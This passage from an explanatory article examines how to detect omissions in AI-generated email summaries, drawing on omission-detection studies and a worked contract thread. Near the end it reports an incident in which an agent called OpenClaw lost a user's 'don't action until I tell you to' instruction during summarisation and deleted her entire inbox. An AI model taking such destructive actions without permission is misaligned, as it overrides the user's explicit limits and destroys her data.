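This rule doesn't catch "Lena approved the quote" with a citation to m3, because Lena did write m3. The program still needs an entailment check. It also can't rely on a general-purpose model to get roles right. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 61.3% of questions about who had requested, written or passed on information, or 68.8% with 50 records per question.

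### Why bank details need a phone call

Bank details are the one kind of value that nobody should accept from the email thread alone. A model may also copy them incorrectly. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) reports that an extraction system got the IBAN, an international account number, right on 80% of 40 invoices. Code can catch most of these mistakes because an IBAN contains two check digits calculated from the rest of the number.

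Fraud is a bigger problem. Suppose someone breaks into Priya's mailbox and writes to Tom from her real address: "We have changed banks. Please use this account." The quotation is genuine, the sender's address is correct and the check digits are valid. The rule for outdated values even helps the criminal, because the new account number is the most recent one and Priya is entitled to change it.

The checks in this section compare a summary with the messages, so they can't detect a fraudulent message. Tom or the bookkeeper has to confirm the bank details with Priya by phone, using a number the company already had. A number in the email could belong to the criminal, and a reply would go to the mailbox the criminal controls. The mail program can help by leaving the account number out of the summary and writing "This message contains new bank details. Call Priya on a number you already have before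 paying."

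## Finding what a summary leaves out

Suppose Tom's mail program runs all the checks described so far and shows this summary on Friday morning:

> "The price is £52,000 [m4]. The offer closes on 10 June [m4]."

Both claims are true, both citations lead to the right message, and no later message changes either value. But the summary leaves out Lena's request not to sign. Tom may remember that he was waiting for her, but a manager who reads only the summary and signs in his absence would have no reason to wait.

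The earlier checks all start with a claim in the summary and look for support in the messages. With an omission, there is no claim to check. The important words are in Lena's message, and nothing in the summary leads the reader to them.

Language models have trouble detecting missing text even in a much easier setting. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document and an edited copy side by side. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the models found added text with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the kind of document. For removed text, the scores fell by an average of 56.9%. The suggested cause is that these models work by relating parts of their input to each other, and a gap gives them nothing to relate. Putting a marker at each gap restored much of the lost performance, but a mail program can't do that without already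 knowing what is missing.

### Who decides what matters

A summary has to leave most things out, so a missing fact is an omission only if the reader needed it. Judgements of need vary a lot. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same medical details, their agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.662 with written grading rules, although in that test a different pair of models graded more details.

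People agree much more easily on whether a summary contains a particular fact. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), participants matched listed facts to sentences in summaries, and their agreement was 0.86. Software helped them by highlighting the most similar sentences and letting them consult language models on hard cases.

People can also learn to agree on what a summary leaves out. For *What's Wrong?* (2024), six students took a training course before marking errors in meeting summaries. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.834 for facts missing entirely and 0.787 for facts partly missing. But Tom, Lena and a bookkeeper have no shared training in what a summary of their thread should contain.

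### Omissions from a message, a thread and an inbox

A summary can leave out part of a message, a whole message or a whole thread. The more it leaves out, the less likely the reader is to come across the missing part by accident.

| Level | Example | Where the reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "Tom accepts the price of £52,000 [m5]" leaves out his next sentence, "I am waiting for Lena." | In the message that the reference opens |
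| Thread | The summary cites only m4 and leaves out Lena's message. | Elsewhere in the same thread |
| Inbox | A daily summary doesn't mention a customer's question. | Only by looking through the inbox |

A summary is probably most likely to leave out a condition near the end of a message, since Gmail's and Apple's summaries in the publicity study drew mostly on the first half of the email.

Ramnath and colleagues use the error type "missed turn" for whole messages that a summary leaves out. A checker has to mark this error by pointing to turns in the conversation, while other errors are marked in the summary itself.

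Ordinary code can help by listing the messages that no claim cites. Below the summary of Tom's thread, it could add "Not cited: Priya, 1 June; Tom, 1 June; Lena, 2 June; Tom, 4 June". A reader who knows that Lena works in legal might well open her message. In a thread of 40 messages, the list would be too long to be much use, and it can't show when the summary leaves out a sentence from a message it cites.

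### A test on one person's inbox

In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) tested the inbox level with Foyer, an agent that decides whether to draft a reply to an email, create a task or ignore it. The test used 231 emails in Italian and English from one person's inbox. The owner labeled 68 of them as needing a reply or a task.

Lucca compared eleven systems. One was a simple classifier, a statistical program that learned from the owner's labels which words and senders go with which decision. Of the generative models, Google's Gemma 4 26B, which had no training on this inbox, missed the fewest emails.

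| | Classifier | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at recognising noise, such as newsletters | 90% | 81% |
| Emails needing action that it ignored | 12 of 68 (18%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Noise emails left in the inbox | 4 | 40 |

The classifier was more accurate overall than Gemma but ignored four times as many emails that needed action. Most of Gemma's mistakes only left clutter in the inbox. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the system that hides more of the important mail.

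Lucca therefore gave each kind of mistake a weight. An unnecessary task or a noise email left in the inbox has a weight of 1, and an unnecessary draft has a weight of 0.5. With those weights, Gemma is the better of the two if a missed email has a weight above about 6.7. But the differences in total weighted error between the leading systems were small enough to be due to chance.

Two changes made the classifier safer. Choosing a better threshold for ignoring an email cut the missed emails from 12 to 7, but left 33 noise emails in the inbox instead of 4. Alternatively, the agent could show the owner any email the classifier labelled both as noise and as needing action. That recovered 3 of the 12 missed emails, and the owner had only 5 flagged emails to check.

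Only 68 emails needed action, so each missed email changes the rate by about 1.5 percentage points. A larger set of 722 emails included the first 231 and many chosen to be difficult. In that set, the classifier ignored 28 of the 120 emails that needed action, while Gemma again ignored 3. Both sets come from the same inbox, and its owner mostly confirmed or corrected labels that models had proposed. Neither system wrote summaries, but an inbox summary that skips an email could affect the reader in the same way as an agent that ignores it.

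The labels also reflect only the owner's view of what needs a reply. Two other people labelled 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's labels. They agreed closely with the owner on the type of message, with scores of 0.81 and 0.86, but hardly at all on whether it needed a reply, with scores of 0.15 and 0.05. The owner thought 18 of the emails needed a reply, while each of the others chose 5. A mail program with no information about its user would probably misjudge many of these emails too.

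### Asking a model what is missing

The obvious way to find omissions is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this on notes from medical consultations, because many doctors now use AI "scribes" that listen to a consultation and draft the note.

They created 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of an accurate note and a copy with one planted error. The error is a missing fact in 298 copies and new or altered content in the other 202. A judge model compared each note with the consultation transcript.

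The researchers tried eight designs for the judge, covering every combination of three choices:

- The instructions ask only about unsupported content, or also about missing information.
- The judge answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- The program asks once, or asks eight times and combines the answers.

To compare the designs, the researchers measured **paired discrimination**, how often the judge rates the faulty note below its accurate version, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was new or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

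A mail program has no accurate version of a summary to compare it with, so it has to judge each summary alone. The design that caught the most omissions this way flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the accurate notes. Neither rewording the instructions nor automatically searching for better instructions produced a usable detector.

These judges did poorly partly because they had to answer without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, one improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on omissions, which is still poor. Judges from a second model family showed the same gap between detecting added content and detecting missing content.

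People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors did about as well on omissions as on other mistakes, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, which would not be good enough for Tom's contract.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question with many small ones:

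1. List the facts in the source, without looking at the summary.
2. Remove duplicates and unsupported facts, and grade the rest by importance.
3. Check whether the summary contains each fact.
4. Flag the summary if any critical fact is missing.

The model can now search for the words of each missing fact instead of having to detect a gap. The researchers tested one version with separate steps and another with one long prompt telling the model to list the facts and then check them.

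| | Separate steps | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Accurate notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | About $0.05 |
| What the warning contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

Even the better version fails to flag almost two-thirds of the notes that omit something. The version with separate steps costs about ten times as much and flags fewer of them, but its warnings are more useful. Tom can act on "Check whether the summary mentions Lena's request" in a few seconds, whereas with a score of 9 he would have to go back through the whole thread.

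The list helps more when the judge gives a separate verdict on each fact. Paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634 when the judge received the list but still gave one score for the whole note, and it reached 0.786 with separate verdicts.

The program also has to act on the verdict on each fact, because a missing fact, like a false claim, changes an average only slightly. Accurate notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

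Both versions rarely notice an omission if the note repeats the missing fact somewhere else. In 57 of the notes, the main statement was missing but a restatement remained, for example in the doctor's reasoning. The version with separate steps caught none of these omissions, and the single prompt caught 4. A two-sentence email summary rarely repeats itself, but a long digest might mention Lena's request under "Background" and leave it out of "Before you sign".

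False alarms rose sharply on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The method with separate steps flagged 22.4% of the notes that earlier reviewers had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may be right, since the reviewers could have missed omissions. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others.

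Fox and colleagues, who designed the method that uses separate steps, work for Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. They released their 500 pairs and instructions, so other researchers can repeat the main test.

### The method applied to Tom's thread

The table compares the facts in Tom's thread with Friday's summary and grades how much each fact matters to him. The grades are invented.

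| Fact | Message | Importance to Tom | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price is £52,000. | m4 | Critical | Yes |
| The offer closes on 10 June. | m4 | Critical | Yes |
| Lena asks her colleagues not to sign until clause 7 is amended. | m3 | Critical | No |
| Tom agreed on condition that legal clears clause 7. | m2 | Supporting | No |
| Tom accepts the price of £52,000. | m5 | Supporting | No |
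| Tom is waiting for Lena. | m5 | Supporting | No |
| Priya first quoted £48,000, open until 12 June. | m1 | Minor | No |

The program flags the summary because it omits Lena's request, which is critical. The program can then add her request to the summary, or it can ask the model for a new summary that includes the request and repeat all the checks on the new summary.

Good email summaries also leave out many facts. "The price is now £52,000, open until 10 June. Tom accepts it, but Lena says not to sign until clause 7 is amended" contains only four of the seven facts, yet Tom needs nothing more. If the program also flagged missing supporting facts, it would reject this summary. Fox and colleagues found that a similar rule caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the accurate ones.

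The grades have to depend on who is reading. For a bookkeeper, only the price may be critical, so Friday's summary would pass. For Lena, "Tom is waiting for Lena" is critical, because she is holding things up.

If the model misses Lena's request when it lists the facts, the later steps can't recover it. In consultations written for the study, the listing step found 646 of 650 facts that the human authors had written down, not counting three consultations whose lists failed a quality check. Emails are often less clear than scripted conversations, so a developer would need to test this step on real threads.

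### Changing the source to test the summary

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary omits a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring whether the same summary becomes less likely. This doesn't require searching the summary for the fact.

The method averages the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to each word or fragment of the summary:

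ℓ(S | X) = (1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Here X is the source, S is the summary, T is its number of words or fragments, and sₜ is the one at position t. The Σ means that the program adds up the logarithms for all T positions. The program then replaces one fact in the source to create a changed source, X′, and calculates the difference:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

For Tom's thread, the program could change "clause 7" to "clause 9" in Lena's message. Suppose a summary that includes her request has an average of −0.9 with the real thread and −1.3 with the changed one. Then Δ is 0.4, because the changed thread makes "clause 7" less likely. Friday's summary doesn't mention the clause, so its average might only fall from −0.80 to −0.81, a Δ of 0.01. (These numbers are invented.) A small Δ suggests that the summary leaves the fact out, so the method uses −Δ as its omission score, and a higher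 score means a more likely omission.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair included a fact that the other left out or made vaguer, for example by changing "nearly three quarters" to "a large share".

They report the results as **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over several replacements for each fact, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825, depending on which of four language models was used. The best of the other methods, a small entailment model that checked whether the summary supported the fact, scored 0.640.

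Some of that success came from changes in wording rather than meaning. Changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source, for example, can also lower the probability of a summary. With one replacement per fact, AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779 before the researchers subtracted the effect of such rewordings, and 0.591 to 0.624 after. The adjusted test covered 76 of the pairs.

With one replacement per fact, one of the models scored 0.888 on quantities but 0.766 on qualifications and 0.719 on reasons for decisions. Lena's "until clause 7 is amended" is closer to a qualification than to a quantity, so 0.766 is the more relevant score for it. The differences are uncertain because each group had 24 pairs or fewer. Twelve of the 80 pairs also had construction faults, but removing them changed the results little.

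A developer has to choose which fact the method tests, so the method doesn't determine which facts are important. It also needs the model's word probabilities. If a mail program already has a list of facts, checking directly whether the summary contains each one is simpler, and Tom can understand the result.

### Learning what people keep

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses doctors' own summaries to train a model to identify what is important in a hospital record. The researchers collected the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences, and labelled whether each sentence's content appeared in the doctor's summary. From these labels, the model learned to predict which sentences of a new record a doctor would include. A language model then checks whether an AI summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and the program reports any it misses.

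For each of 25 AI summaries, two doctors reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked suggested omissions and ten from a system in which a language model judged importance directly. The doctors didn't know which system had made each suggestion. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the other system. When both doctors had to agree, the averages fell to 2.84 and 0.68.

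These figures measure how many of the suggestions were right, but not how many omissions the program missed. The doctors would have had to read each record in full, about 580 sentences, to find that out. They also saw a short AI-written explanation beside each suggestion, which may have influenced them.

Few people write summaries of their own email, so a mail program would have to learn what to include from other behaviour, such as which messages Tom opens, answers or forwards. If Tom usually ignores messages from legal, the program might learn to leave them out, and he would be even less likely to see Lena's request.

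Lin and colleagues also describe MED-OMIT, which measures the importance of a medical fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. A mail program could do something similar by asking a model what Tom should do next, with and without a particular fact. The answer is to wait if Lena's request is included, but may be to sign if it's left out, so the request belongs in the summary. This test doesn't depend on Tom's past behaviour, but it requires the program to identify what he is trying to decide.

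### What carries over to email

Apart from Lucca's inbox study, most of this evidence comes from medical notes and meetings. The basic difficulty should be the same in email, because an omission leaves no text to check in any summary. Omissions may also be very common. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records that found 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. These studies include no comparable count for email.

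The detection rates are less likely to carry over to email. A medical note is supposed to be fairly complete, so a missing fact often matters. An email summary as short as Gmail's leaves out most facts, so an email checker depends much more on how it grades each fact's importance. People reading email have less of a shared standard for importance than doctors do.

A program can list the facts in Tom's five short messages far more easily than those in a long hospital record.

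A developer can measure the detection rate on email by building a test the way Fox and colleagues did. They took accurate medical notes and removed one fact from each, so they knew what was missing. Because the notes often repeated themselves, only 71 of 126 attempts to fully remove a fact passed their checks. This should be easier with short email summaries. The developer would also need ordinary summaries from real threads to set the threshold, because the medical notes produced many more false alarms outside the constructed test.

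### Lists of items a summary must keep

A developer can avoid some of the difficulty of grading importance by deciding in advance that a summary must always include certain items. For email, a sensible list would include refusals, conditions, deadlines and requests, because a reader who misses one of these can easily do the wrong thing or fail to act when they should.

Requests not to do something need particular protection. In the coding sessions that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined, summaries dropped these requests and instructions about how to work, taken together, six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, which used records of coding agents, summaries kept at most 28.6% of naturally occurring instructions of this kind.

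The same kind of omission caused damage in an inbox in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explains that this had worked in a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to summarise its own history, and the summary left out the instruction. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox.

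*Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting such instructions separately, so that they don't depend on the summary. A mail program could do this in four steps:

1. Before writing the summary, search each message for refusals, conditions, deadlines and requests.
2. Store each one with its exact words and message identifier.
3. Remove items that a later message has settled or replaced.
4. Check the finished summary for each remaining item, and add any missing ones word for word.

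Lena's sentence is a request, refuses permission to sign and sets a condition, so the program has three chances to find it. The summary then becomes:

> "The price is £52,000 [m4]. The offer closes on 10 June [m4]. Lena: 'Please do not sign until clause 7 is amended' [m3]."

Copying her exact words means the program can't introduce a new mistake while correcting the omission.

A fixed list also makes the check easier to test. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) used three yes-or-no questions on 522 support cases: whether the summary covered the customer's issue, whether it included what the support agent had promised, and whether it was true to the conversation. A judge based on GPT-4o did better than human annotators on almost every measure when compared against an expert's answers. Support cases are fairly similar to email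 threads, but the questions cover only two things a summary could leave out, so they wouldn't catch a missing deadline unless it was part of the issue or the promise.

The list can also contain too much. Many newsletters include a deadline and a request, such as "Order by Sunday", and 53 of the 231 emails in Lucca's sample were newsletters. The program could apply the list only to messages from people the reader has written to, but it would miss a first email from a new customer. It could instead include new senders and exclude only mass mailings, but the summary would be longer.

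Old items are a problem too. If Lena clears an amended clause on Tuesday 9 June and the program still shows her request, Tom may let the quote expire on Wednesday. When she clears the clause, the program should replace her request with her new message. If it's unclear whether that message settles the matter, the program should show both.

A list this short can't cover everything a reader might need. Suppose Lena writes on Thursday, "I'm on leave from Monday." The program could leave this out, because it isn't a refusal, a condition, a deadline or a request. But Tom needs Lena's answer before Priya's offer closes on Wednesday 10 June, so he has only Friday to get it.
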